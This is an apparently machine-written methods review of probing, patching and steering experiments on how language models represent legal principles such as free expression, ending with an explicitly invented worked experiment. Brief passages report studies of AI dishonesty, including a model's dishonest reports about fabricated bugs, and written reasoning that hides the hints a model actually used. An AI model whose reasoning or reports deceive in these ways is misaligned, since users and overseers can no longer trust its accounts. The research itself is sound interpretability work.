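A correlation of 0.882 sounds impressive, but the study doesn't mention calculating it on cases held out from the probe. If the same cases were used for both, high correlations are partly built in. For Claude's scores $y$,

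$$\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(w\cdot c_j,\,y)=\mathrm{Cov}(w\cdot x,\,y).$$

A lightly penalised probe can fit almost any scores on so few training cases. The right-hand side is then close to the variance of $y$, which is positive, so the components' covariances must also be positive on average. Some components would seem to track the principles even if the scores were random. A heavier penalty reduces this effect without removing it. To test for it, the author could fit $w$ on four fifths of the cases and calculate the correlations on the rest, or repeat the analysis with shuffled scores.

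Removing the early layers' contributions to the residual stream had almost no effect on the correlations, but the early layers may still matter. If the author subtracted these contributions from the sum after the run, the later layers had already received them as input and could have copied the relevant information.

The author also looked at which tokens the ten most strongly correlated heads attended to. For free expression, the heads attended little to words such as "speech", "press" and "censor", somewhat more to general legal terms, and most to other tokens. The author takes this as a sign that the model combines meaning from across the text. But keywords make up a small share of any statement of facts, so a head that attended to all tokens equally would also attend mostly to other tokens. By the later layers, a comma can also carry information that earlier layers moved there from "censor".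 Contrastive passages would better test what the heads' contributions depend on.

### Patching tuned states into base models

The first intervention was activation patching. The author replaced a base model's activations with those from its tuned version in layers where the tuned activations correlated strongly with the principles. The patched model then wrote an opinion from the original prompt.

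Only Gemma 2 27B gave the intended result, naming the principles that its tuned version had found. Most of the other patched models named no targeted principle in any of the 12 test cases. Much of their output was incoherent and resembled what the base models wrote without patching, including end-of-text markers and search-engine spam.

The successful copying of activations in Gemma doesn't show that a representation of free expression caused the opinion. The copied activations contain everything that tuning changed at those layers, including that the prompt calls for an answer, what format the answer should take, and perhaps which principle the model will name. Copying a full layer in effect joins the tuned model's lower layers to the base model's upper ones. If the lower layers' output already encodes "Free Expression" as the answer, the upper layers only have to turn it into text.

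Two comparisons would help show whether the result depends on the model's representation of the principle. One is to patch layers where the activations hardly correlate with the principles. If that worked equally well, the correlation would not explain the success. The other is to copy only the tuned activation's component along the free-expression direction and leave the rest of the base model's activation unchanged. If Gemma then wrote coherent opinions that named free expression in the right cases, the result would depend on the representation of that principle.

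The failures are equally ambiguous, because the later layers of the other base models may have been unable to use the tuned states, or the author may have replaced too few of them. Laubrock repaired base models' answers almost completely by copying tuned states, but those answers were single words. An opinion is hundreds of tokens long, and the base model can make a mistake at any of them.

For Qwen 2.5 7B, the patched base model named targeted principles in 10 of the 12 cases, compared with 7 for the tuned model that supplied the activations. The author marks this result with an asterisk because a patched model shouldn't outperform the source of its activations. The difference may be chance. If both models faced the same 12 cases, the two-sided p-value is at least 0.25. It would be 0.25 if the patched model succeeded in three cases where the tuned one failed, and never the reverse.

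A more useful comparison would be with the unpatched Qwen base model, but the discussion gives no figure for it. The prompt names all five principles, so a model that copied the list would name the right one every time. The author thinks Qwen's base models started with more of the relevant structure. If so, the patch may have added little.

### Steering Gemma in both directions

The steering experiment also used Gemma 2 27B. At every token, the author added or subtracted directions correlated with each principle. Steering strengths of up to 500 in either direction had little effect, so the author switched to strengths of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 times the length of the residual stream vector. The smallest of these was about four times the largest earlier strength, which implies a typical vector length of around 20,000.

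The next layer rescales the activation, so the change in its direction is more informative than the size of the push. A push at right angles to an activation turns it by about 6 degrees if the push is 0.1 times the activation's length, 27 degrees at 0.5 times and 45 degrees at 1. At 0.5 and above, Gemma wrote multilingual gibberish or repeated a single character. At 0.1 it still wrote readable opinions, and the author compared the principles ranked in them with those ranked in unsteered opinions.

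| Push | Target more prominent | Target less prominent | Not classified in the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 11 of 25 (newly mentioned) | 4 (lower rank) | 10 |
| −0.1 | 7 of 25 | 5 (no longer mentioned) | 13 |

The categories don't quite match. The 11 cases at +0.1 are only those where the principle was absent before, so it may have risen in rank in some of the ten unclassified cases. It may also have fallen in rank without disappearing in some of the 13 unclassified cases at −0.1.

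With the positive push, rises outnumbered falls 11 to 4, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely. Two more rises among the unclassified cases would lower that to 4.9%, so the conclusion depends on cases the discussion doesn't describe. At −0.1, the 7 to 5 split is in the wrong direction and is consistent with chance (p = 0.77).

Assuming equal odds is also wrong for the positive push, because an absent principle can appear but can't fall. If 18 of the 25 unsteered opinions omitted the target, and any push of this size in any direction made an omitted principle appear half the time, the expected number of new mentions would be 9. In that case, 97% of experiments would give between 5 and 13, so the observed 11 would be unremarkable.

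Comparing steering at +0.1 with steering at −0.1 is fairer, because both pushes are the same size. The target principle became more prominent in at least 11 of 25 cases (44%) at +0.1 and in 7 of 25 (28%) at −0.1. If these are treated as separate samples, the difference isn't significant (p = 0.38), although four more rises at +0.1 would make it significant. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 44% and 28% would require about 140 cases for each sign. If the 25 include the same court case steered towards several principles, they contain less information than 25 independent cases.

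Among the classified cases, rises exceed falls by 7 at +0.1 and by 2 at −0.1. Half the difference between these figures, 2.5 cases, is the effect of the sign, and their average, 4.5 cases, is the effect common to both pushes. On these incomplete figures, disturbing the model at all did more to make principles prominent than the direction of the push did.

In *Roe v. Wade*, the unsteered opinion didn't mention free expression. Steering towards free expression made it appear fifth and last, with the comment that it was "not directly relevant in this case". Steering away from it also made it appear. The author cites *Roe* to show how unpredictable steering can be, but still counts steering towards free expression as having produced the target principle. A mention that dismisses the principle is poor evidence that the model applied it.

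The ranking can also miss real changes. In *Trump v. Hawaii*, a case about restrictions on entry from several mostly Muslim countries, privacy or liberty ranked fifth in the unsteered opinion. Steering at −0.1 removed it, as intended. At +0.1 it stayed fifth even though the opinion endorsed it more emphatically, so a count based on rank would record no change.

Similar reversals occur with directions learned from far more data. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) describes a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that a probe learned from 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Amplifying it usually intensified partisan content, but sometimes produced left-leaning text where right-leaning text was expected, or the reverse. A shortage of cases is therefore not the only possible explanation for the result in *Roe*. Reversing the sign did work in Liga and Yu's pilot on moral judgements, though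 they had chosen the signs by trial and error.

Three missing comparisons limit what the steering results can show. First, the study doesn't report steering along random directions. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* made that comparison for a direction of moral stance and found effects that were modest but larger than those of random directions. Second, the legal study doesn't report how often the ranking changes between unsteered runs. If the author sampled the opinions with some randomness, a principle in fifth place could appear in some runs and not others even without steering. Third, the study discusses only the targeted principle. The steered opinions already rank the others, so the author could check, without running the model again, whether steering towards free expression makes due process appear just as often.

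A smaller problem is that 0.1 was chosen after looking at the outputs, so that strength will tend to look better than it would on new cases. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) reports a comparable experiment more cautiously. It steered two Llama models' verdicts on regulatory compliance at four strengths on two groups of cases, making 16 comparisons. None showed a significant improvement in accuracy. Steering in the negative direction seemed to reduce accuracy in several of them, but the paper treats those results as exploratory because it did not correct for multiple comparisons.

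### The author's own reading

The author warns that simple interventions are unlikely to produce precisely targeted behaviour, even where activations correlate with a principle, and that steering can destabilise a model, and doesn't claim to have found a reliable way to control a model's behaviour. Because estimates from so few cases are noisy, the author ran the permutation tests.

The author draws the practical lesson that a heavily steered model can write opinions that look much like ordinary ones while behaving unpredictably elsewhere. Internal probes might then reveal instability that a narrow set of behavioural tests would miss. That is plausible, but the study doesn't test whether probes can do this. A probe will register steering along its own direction. To be useful, it would also have to detect disturbances it wasn't designed to find, without flagging normal opinions.

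The author next proposes to study whether links between activations and behaviour in open models could help predict the internal structure of closed models, whose activations outsiders can't record. This would require a reliable link in the open models, which the steering results don't provide.

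## Whether the reasoning changed or only the wording

Steering can make an opinion mention free expression without changing its legal reasoning. The steered opinion in *Roe v. Wade*, for example, mentioned the principle and then dismissed it. An experimenter should therefore decide in advance what would count as a change in reasoning. The opinion might name the principle, apply it to the facts, give it weight against a competing principle, or reach a different ruling.

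### Four outcomes

Suppose the clerk's post about the mayor also listed the addresses of flooded homes, and he removed the list two days later when the city asked. The residents' privacy now competes with his freedom of expression. The opinions below are invented. The first represents the unsteered model's output, and the others represent possible results of steering.

| Opinion | Named | Applied | Given weight | Ruling changed |
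|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The clerk published residents' addresses without permission. The dismissal was lawful." | no | no | no | – |
| "Freedom of expression is irrelevant here. The clerk published residents' addresses without permission. The dismissal was lawful." | yes | no | no | no |
| "Freedom of expression protects criticism of how the mayor handled a flood. But publishing addresses always justifies dismissal. The dismissal was lawful." | yes | yes | no | no |
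| "Because freedom of expression protects the clerk's criticism, a brief disclosure would have justified only a reprimand. Two days was not brief. The dismissal was lawful." | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "Freedom of expression protects the clerk's criticism. A reprimand would have protected the residents without silencing him. The dismissal was unlawful." | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "The clerk meant well and deserved better from the city. The dismissal was unlawful." | no | no | no | yes |

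A program that counts mentions of the principle would give the second and fifth opinions the same score, and one that counts rulings would give the last two the same score. An opinion can also apply the principle without naming it, for example by holding that a city may not punish people for telling others what the mayor did.

Weight is the hardest of these to judge from a single opinion, because a model can write that a principle "weighs heavily" and still rule as it would have without steering. A better test varies the strength of the competing interest. Suppose the unsteered model upholds the clerk's dismissal once the list has 10 addresses, but the steered model upholds it only once the list has 1,000. Steering may have given free expression more weight against privacy. To check this, the experimenter should run the same series with a clerk who posted the addresses without any criticism.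 If the threshold rises just as much, steering has made the model more lenient towards the clerk for some other reason.

### A general direction for approval

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a direction that could have this effect. They asked the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and recorded its activations at the last token. They computed the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. At layer 28 of 48, it accounted for 26.3% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's choices.

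Steering along this direction also changed whether the model rated news headlines as positive or negative, even though that task used different answer letters. It shifted choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect" but had no detectable effect on choices between neutral words like "apple" and "banana". Lu and colleagues conclude that the model uses one axis for both what is good and what is true. For truth, they report a correlation of 0.995 between activations' positions on this axis and on one derived from true and false statements about the alphabet. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if true and false statements form two tight clusters, any two directions that separate the clusters well will give a correlation close to 1.

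The results on written reasoning matter more for legal opinions. Lu and colleagues had the model write its reasoning before its answer, and steered it towards or against the correct answer. When steered to accept that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, it justified "No" by describing how they differ and "Yes" by describing how biologists classify them. In all eight models tested, stronger steering produced more false reasoning consistent with the answer.

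They also asked for open-ended evaluations of 30 disputed claims, such as that aliens have visited Earth. Steering changed the stance of the conclusion (slope 0.79) more than the stance of the reasoning (slope 0.47). A language model judge still rated 66.7% of the arguments as sound under the strongest steering towards opposition, and 36.7% under the strongest steering towards support. The difference may arise because many of the claims were conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, which are easier to oppose with sound arguments.

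This is good evidence that a general evaluative direction can shape a rationale, but weaker evidence that the model normally reaches a verdict first and then writes reasons to fit it. The steering formula adds the direction at every token. If that includes the tokens of the rationale as the model writes them, the edit could push each sentence towards agreement without any earlier verdict. Steering only at the question would separate these two explanations. The experiments also test only whether changing the direction can control the output, so they leave open how much the direction contributes when the model runs without steering.

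The finding suggests a rival explanation for the effects of legal steering. If the speaker won most of the cases used to build a free-expression direction, the direction will partly encode approval of the speaker's claim. Steering along it could make the model side with the clerk and then give the most obvious reason. Because the dispute is about a post criticising the mayor, that reason is free expression. The opinion would name and apply the principle, and the ruling would change, even though the edit added only approval.

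An experimenter can distinguish the two explanations with questions on which they make different predictions:

| Question | If steering adds approval | If steering adds free expression |
|---|---|---|
| Was it unlawful to dismiss the clerk for his post? | more "yes" | more "yes" |
| Was it lawful to dismiss the clerk for his post? | more "yes" | more "no" |
| Should the neighbour win her claim about the fence? | more "yes" | no change |
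| Which area of law governs the clerk's case? | little change | more "free expression" |

The second question can tell the two explanations apart only if steering makes the model more likely to agree. If steering instead makes the model more sympathetic to whoever brings the claim, both explanations predict more "no" answers, and the fence dispute is needed to tell them apart. The prediction for the last question follows from Lu and colleagues' expectation that their axis has little influence when the model doesn't have to take a stance.

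The experimenter can also split the free-expression direction into a part along the evaluative axis and a remainder, then steer with each at the same strength. If the evaluative part alone produces the same opinions, the experiment gives no reason to attribute them to the principle. If the remainder still makes the model apply free expression to the right cases, general approval can't fully explain the effect.

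### Features that respond to a few words

A direction labelled "legal reasoning" or "balancing of interests" could also turn out to track set phrases. Ma, Liang and colleagues tested this for SAE features that seem to track reasoning in general, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026). For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between written reasoning and ordinary web text. They then inserted into the web text a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature, such as three single words or one three-word phrase.

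This activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates, depending on the combination. Those figures include features with responses as small as 0.2 standard deviations. Counting only large responses, of at least 0.8 standard deviations, gives 23% to 66% in the main results. Ma and colleagues also classified each feature by its strongest response to any of several insertion methods, which makes a small response easier to find.

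They give a mathematical reason to expect such features, based on an SAE's penalty for active features. In their simplified model, where the learned directions are perpendicular and have length 1, a penalty of weight $\lambda$ shrinks every feature's coefficient by $\lambda/2$, and any coefficient smaller than that becomes zero. Suppose a cue such as "wait" contributes 3 along one direction, while the reasoning contributes a total length of about 3 spread randomly over 100 directions, or roughly 0.3 along each. With $\lambda=1$, the cue's coefficient falls to 2.5, while about nine in ten of the reasoning coefficients become zero. A legal SAE could likewise keep a feature for the phrase "matter of public concern" while losing most of the many ways of applying that standard to facts.

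Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted words. For each feature, a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, searched for text that activated it without containing reasoning, and for paraphrases of reasoning that didn't activate it. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. This test is very strict, since the search had up to ten rounds and could use the results of earlier attempts. It would be more informative if Ma and colleagues had also shown that a feature known to track an abstract concept can pass. They acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features, which their test of single features would miss.

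They also steered with three of the candidate features and describe the results as minimal changes or declines. One decline was large, from 37.9% to 13.6% on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions. Guessing would give 25%, so that model had probably stopped giving readable answers.

A researcher can easily adapt the insertion test to law by adding "First Amendment" and "matter of public concern" to the printer's case about late delivery. If a free-expression feature becomes as active there as in the clerk's case, it is probably responding to those phrases.

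### Written reasoning and the computation behind it

An opinion that applies the principle perfectly may still misrepresent how the model reached its ruling. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls written reasoning faithful when it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on. It separates faithfulness from validity, because a model can accurately report a bad argument or write a good one that it didn't use. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) cites a stricter standard, which requires reasoning to be procedurally sound, causally relevant and complete. It reports that current methods often fail all three requirements.

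*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that models often base an answer on a hint planted in the prompt without mentioning the hint. They may also keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on the answer. The written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task, as it may for a long calculation. But a model could plausibly guess from the facts alone that the clerk will win.

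Errors in written reasoning are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), 31.6% of correct answers to the hardest mathematics problems came with invalid reasoning. Models trained on reasoning swapped between unrelated problems still solved 82% of problems like those in training. But the paper points out that useful reasoning could have occurred internally, so these figures don't measure faithfulness. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), 434 of 697 wrong answers on counting tasks did not follow from the visible reasoning. However, the sample included only wrong answers, and some providers show only a paraphrase of the model's reasoning.

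A direct test is to edit the model's written reasoning and see whether its ruling changes. The experimenter could stop the model just before its ruling, replace "the post concerned the city's response to a flood" with "the post concerned the clerk's own pay", and let it finish. If the model almost always gives the same ruling after such edits, the written analysis is weak evidence about how it decides. The model could also ignore the edit because it contradicts the facts in the prompt, so the experimenter should run a second version with the prompt changed to match the edit.

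### Concepts a model can put into words

Some internal representations are more closely tied to what a model can report than others. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, identify them by measuring how small changes in an activation affect later output. For each layer $\ell$, they compute

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

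the average effect of an activation at token $t$ on the final-layer activations at that token and later ones. They average over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the model's output matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, which on average makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later.

Experiments on Anthropic's Claude models show how to test whether an edit changes the reasoning or only the wording. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and the direction for "spider" is active although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing its value with that of the direction for "ant" changes the answer to "6". This edit changes something the model inferred from the concept, whereas merely adding the word "ant" to the output would not. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the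 intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Another experiment used eight passages, including one in Spanish. The direction for the language's name was active at similar rates in every task. Replacing the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one changed the language the model named, and changed the author it named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A free-expression representation might likewise determine which principle a model names and have no effect on its ruling, so an experimenter can't infer one of the four outcomes from another.

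An opinion may also omit a concern that the model represents. Gurnee and colleagues wrote the start of the model's answer, using an option it had previously rejected, such as keeping food cheap at the expense of animal welfare. The direction for "BUT" became strongly active, yet the model still argued for that option in 88% of cases. This result shows only an association.

A training experiment provides causal evidence that a model's representations of ethical concepts affect its honesty. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when asked, then tested its honesty without asking for reflections. On reports about fabricated software bugs, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. Removing the directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. On a second test,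 the removal made both models more deceptive, raising the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 and the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of that effect was not specific to the training.

The method fits free expression imperfectly because each direction represents a single token. It could supply a direction for "speech" but not for a principle whose name takes several tokens, although Gurnee and colleagues propose extensions for phrases. The directions are also defined by their effect on output words, so steering along "speech" would probably produce speech vocabulary. A legal version of the spider test would swap "speech" for "contract" and ask the model what the city must prove to justify the dismissal. If the model then described a different legal test, the edit would have changed more than the model's vocabulary. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026)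 announces public code and a demonstration on open models, so outside researchers could try this.

### Grading legal reasoning

Lawyers need to judge whether an opinion applies a principle correctly, and their judgement can differ sharply from automatic measures. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, then used two methods to extract the parts of each case that best explained its prediction. Extracts from one method, MaRC, scored 0.61 for how well they preserved the prediction on their own, compared with 0.25 for random extracts, and 0.78 for how much removing them weakened it, compared with 0.45.

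A legal expert who read only the extracts judged them much less favorably. In seven of ten cases, MaRC's extracts neither supported a finding of violation nor were enough to reach one. The other method's extracts failed both criteria in nine cases. Many extracts were meaningless fragments, such as "the city . 6 . on an". Text that explains a classifier's prediction therefore need not contain a legal reason. Researchers should grade legal quality separately from causal influence, because a persuasive opinion also need not explain the model's ruling.

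The title refers to experts disagreeing with the methods, and the study doesn't measure how often experts disagree with one another. A single expert graded the extracts and could easily have told broken fragments from the whole paragraphs a human colleague had selected. The process for developing the guidelines is a better model for other researchers. Four legal experts independently labelled a few decisions, discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines, repeating this until they had covered twelve. They also graded support separately from sufficiency, which is useful for steered opinions because an opinion can cite a fact that favours free expression without giving enough reason to rule for the speaker.

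For a steering experiment, the rubric should contain a separate question for each of the four outcomes. To count as application, for example, an opinion must identify a fact from the prompt that brings the dispute under the principle. At least two lawyers should grade each opinion without knowing whether or how the experimenter steered the model. The set should include steered opinions, unsteered opinions, and opinions steered along random directions. Garbled text would reveal the steering, so the experimenter should check the opinions for fluency before the lawyers grade them. The lawyers could also grade a second copy of each opinion, with "freedom of expression" replaced by "Principle A", to show how much their grades depend on the name.

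The usual measure of agreement between two graders is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of opinions on which they agree and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. Suppose two lawyers agree on 88% of opinions. If each marks half of them as applying the principle, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.76. If each marks 90%, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is only 0.33. Researchers should report kappa for each question, since lawyers will probably agree more about whether an opinion names a principle than about how much weight it gives it.

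Language models can grade far more opinions than lawyers can, but their reliability depends on the task. Lu and colleagues' automatic judge agreed well with experts on 120 responses, with kappas of 0.87 for factual correctness and 0.83 for logical consistency. In the human-rights study, the best language model reached only 0.40 for sufficiency and 0.29 for support. The 95% interval for the sufficiency figure, based on 30 sets of extracts, runs from 0.05 to 0.71, which is too wide to justify replacing the lawyers.

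## A worked test for free expression

The following experiment tests whether a model uses a representation of free expression when it writes an opinion. Its cases and results are invented to show how a researcher would run such a test and interpret the numbers.

### Four versions of one dismissal

The design relies on a rule of American constitutional law. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a case about a private operator of public-access television channels, the US Supreme Court wrote that the Free Speech Clause "constrains governmental actors and protects private actors". The National League of Cities explained in *1st Amendment Doesn’t Apply to Private Entities Operating Public Access Channels* (2019) that the 5–4 ruling lets such an operator ban speakers for the content of their speech, which a government running the same channels could not do.

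The experimenter can therefore change whether the principle governs a dispute without changing what anyone said. She starts with this scenario:

*The clerk works for the city and his brother works for the bakery. The clerk wrote a post saying that the mayor botched the flood response. He also missed two shifts. His employer dismissed him for the post, not for the missed shifts.*

Exchanging "city" and "bakery" changes the employer, and exchanging "post" and "missed shifts" changes the reason for the dismissal. This gives four versions with exactly the same words:

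| Clerk's employer | Dismissed for the post | Dismissed for the missed shifts |
|---|---|---|
| City | free expression governs | does not govern |
| Bakery | does not govern | does not govern |

The question that follows in the prompt is whether the dismissal violated the US Constitution. This wording excludes statutes and contracts that might protect a private employee, and it doesn't mention free expression.

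The private employer has to be clearly private. According to Willamette Law Online's summary of *Halleck* (2019), a private body can count as a state actor if it performs a traditional, exclusive public function. Neither running public-access channels nor baking bread is such a function.

The missed shifts must also carry no message. If the clerk missed them to join a picket line, lawyers could disagree about which cell the case belongs in. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, describes two cases that show why. In *Spence v. Washington*, a student hung a flag upside down with a peace sign on it. The Court asked whether he meant to convey a message and whether people were likely to understand it, and answered yes to both. In *United States v. O'Brien*, a man burned his draft card in protest, but the Court held that the government had punished him for destroying the card and not for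 his message.

This design tests for the constitutional principle, which is narrower than the everyday idea that people should be able to speak their minds. A model could also apply the everyday idea to the bakery, so a negative result would not show that the model lacks that idea.

### What subtraction cancels

Suppose the text that all four versions share contributes 1 to an activation's score along some direction. The score rises by 2 if the clerk works for the city, by 3 if the employer dismissed him for the post, and by another 4 if both are true. The four scores are 10 (city, post), 3 (city, shifts), 4 (bakery, post) and 1 (bakery, shifts).

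| Comparison | Difference | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| City, post against bakery, shifts | 10 − 1 = 9 | employer, reason, combination |
| City, post against city, shifts | 10 − 3 = 7 | reason, combination |
| City, post against bakery, post | 10 − 4 = 6 | employer, combination |
| All four | 10 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 4 | combination only |

Researchers usually find a free-expression direction by comparing free-expression cases with unrelated ones, as in the first row. More than half of the difference between them comes from the separate effects of the employer and the reason. Using all four cells cancels both effects, along with the effect of any word pair or sentence position that depends on only one of the two facts.

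*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to activations. Its two facts are whether an answer is correct and whether the model judges it correct. It averages over cells to isolate each fact and cancel their combination, whereas the legal test keeps the combination.

The cancellation works only if all four cells use the same scenario. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the two sets of prompts used to build a steering direction often also differ in length, syntax, answer format and framing. If the city cases about posts were the only ones taken from real judgments, their style would remain after the subtraction.

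Several other explanations remain even with perfectly matched text. The combination might reflect a stock phrase such as "public employee speech", which the model associates with the two facts together. It might also reflect the verdict, since the clerk can win on constitutional grounds only in the governed cell. To rule out the verdict, the experimenter fits the direction on scenarios where the post also gave the addresses of flooded homes and the clerk should lose in every cell.

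The combination could also be a by-product of the model's arithmetic. Suppose a layer squares the sum of the employer's 2 and the reason's 3. The four results are 25, 4, 9 and 0, so the subtraction gives 12 even though nothing represents the principle. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, considers whether models represent some combinations "by accident". The experimenter can estimate such effects by crossing the employer with an irrelevant fact, such as whether the dismissal letter arrived on a Monday or a Friday. If that combination is just as large, the original one is weak evidence of a legal concept.

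### Fitting the direction and fixing the choices

The experimenter writes 360 scenarios, each in four versions. She uses 120 to fit the direction, 40 to choose the settings and 200 for the test. All four versions of a scenario stay in the same group, and no occupation or message appears in more than one group. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) splits its prompts similarly, using 45 to construct each direction, 32 for calibration and 128 for the initial evaluation.

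She records activations at the last token of the facts, before the model reads the question. The model cannot yet know that it will have to write an opinion, so the direction is less likely to encode an answer it has already chosen. If $\bar h$ is the average activation in a cell, the direction is

$$v \propto \bar h_{\text{city, post}}-\bar h_{\text{city, shifts}}-\bar h_{\text{bakery, post}}+\bar h_{\text{bakery, shifts}}.$$

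This vector may still overlap with the employer direction, $\bar h_{\text{city, shifts}}-\bar h_{\text{bakery, shifts}}$, and the reason direction, $\bar h_{\text{bakery, post}}-\bar h_{\text{bakery, shifts}}$, so she removes the parts of $v$ that lie along them. The three ungoverned cells then have the same average value along $v$ in the fitting data, so swapping that value should not also swap the employer or the reason. If almost nothing of $v$ is left, this method has found no separate direction for the principle at that layer.

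She uses the 40 development scenarios to choose the layer and check the scoring. The outcome is the graders' judgment of whether the opinion applies free expression to the facts, made without knowing which edit, if any, she used. She then writes down the layer, token, edit, rubric and predictions, and doesn't change them after seeing the test results.

### Running the test

The test first runs the model without edits. The direction's value averages 4.0 in the governed cases and about 0.5 in each of the other cells, so it still tracks the combination on new scenarios. The model applies free expression in 80% of the governed cases, 10% of the bakery cases about posts, 4% of the city cases about missed shifts and 2% of the bakery cases about missed shifts.

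The main comparison is between the two cells about posts, because the clerk is dismissed for speech in both. The natural contrast is 80 − 10 = 70 points. Che and Li run their swaps only if the 95% interval for the natural contrast excludes zero. This rule is sensible because dividing by a contrast close to zero would produce meaningless fractions.

Next, the experimenter copies each governed case's value along $v$ into its bakery match. The share of opinions applying free expression in the bakery cases rises from 10% to 34%, so installation is 24/70 = 0.34. Copying values the other way lowers the share in the governed cases from 80% to 31%, so removal is 49/70 = 0.70.

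To measure rescue, she replaces the early activation at the word "city" with the one from "bakery" in the matched case. This lowers the share from 80% to 30%. Restoring only the direction's natural value at the later layer raises it to 55%, which recovers 25 of the 50 points lost, so rescue is 25/50 = 0.50. The use strength is the larger of removal and rescue, which is 0.70.

She also repeats the installation with other edits:

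| Edit to the bakery cases about posts | Opinions applying free expression |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Free-expression value | 34% |
| Due-process direction, same size of push | 14% |
| 50 random directions, same size of push | 11% on average, 14% at most |
| Whole activation from the governed case | 66% |

Due process is a demanding comparison because, like free expression, it restrains government but not private employers. The experimenter builds the due process direction from four separate cells, which combine a government or private employer with a tenured employee's complaint about either being denied a hearing or miscalculated holiday pay. The low figure of 14% for this direction suggests that constitutional disputes in general do not explain the 24-point effect. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* uses similar controls, including a random direction and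 the direction for another task.

Copying the whole activation transfers 56 of the 70 points, or 80% of the contrast, so the information at this site accounts for most of the difference in behaviour. The single direction transfers 24 points, or 43% of what the whole activation transfers. If the direction had transferred far more than the whole activation, the experimenter should have suspected a dormant pathway.

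Installing the value in all three ungoverned cells helps to show what it represents. Suppose the model applies free expression only if it registers both a government employer and dismissal for speech. The predictions are then:

| What the direction represents | Bakery, post | City, shifts | Bakery, shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government employer | rises | no change | no change |
| Dismissal for speech | no change | rises | no change |
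| The principle governs | rises | rises | rises |

In the invented results, the shares rise by 24, 19 and 15 points, which suggests that the direction represents the principle rather than either fact alone. But we would expect the same pattern if the direction represented the phrase "First Amendment", so the graders still have to distinguish applying the principle from naming it.

### Interpreting high and low results

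Installation and removal could both be high, both low, or different from each other:

| Installation | Removal | Likely explanation | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The direction carries most of the contrast | Repeat at an earlier layer, to check that it is not just a preference for certain output words |
| High | Low | The model has another copy of the information | Remove the copies together |
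| Low | High | The direction works only alongside other signals | Install those signals with it |
| Low | Low | The direction or site is wrong, the method is too weak, or the model does not use the representation | Copy the whole activation |

The results, 0.34 and 0.70, are closest to the third row. The governed opinions depend heavily on the direction, but setting its value alone often fails to make the model apply free expression to a bakery. A plausible reason is that later layers still receive information from other tokens that the clerk works for the bakery. To test this, the experimenter could also install the difference between the two employers. If this explanation is right, the installation result should rise well above 0.34, and the increase should be larger than the effect of installing the employer difference alone.

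The gap between installation and removal can itself be written as a comparison of four cells:

| Rest of the input | Value from the bakery case | Value from the governed case |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery case | 10% | 34% |
| Governed case | 31% | 80% |

Changing only the direction's value adds 24 points, and changing only the rest of the input adds 21. The remaining 80 − 31 − 34 + 10 = 25 points appear only when both change. This formula compares the results of particular edits and does not divide up causal responsibility in the unedited model, so it does not show that the direction is responsible for 24 of the 70 points and shares responsibility for another 25. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), which uses the same formula for edits to activations, cautions against that interpretation.

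### How many cases the test needs

The precision of these results depends on how many opinions change in either direction. If a share $d$ of $n$ independent pairs changes and the net change is $\delta$, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}}.$$

Che and Li's test of a natural feature value can be used to check the formula. Of 400 answers, 18 changed to declining and 12 changed back to answering, a net change of 1.5 points. The formula gives a margin of 2.7 points, which matches their published interval.

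If 30% of pairs change and the changes almost cancel, the margins are:

| Pairs | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 25 | 21 |
| 50 | 15 |
| 100 | 11 |
| 200 | 8 |
| 400 | 5 |

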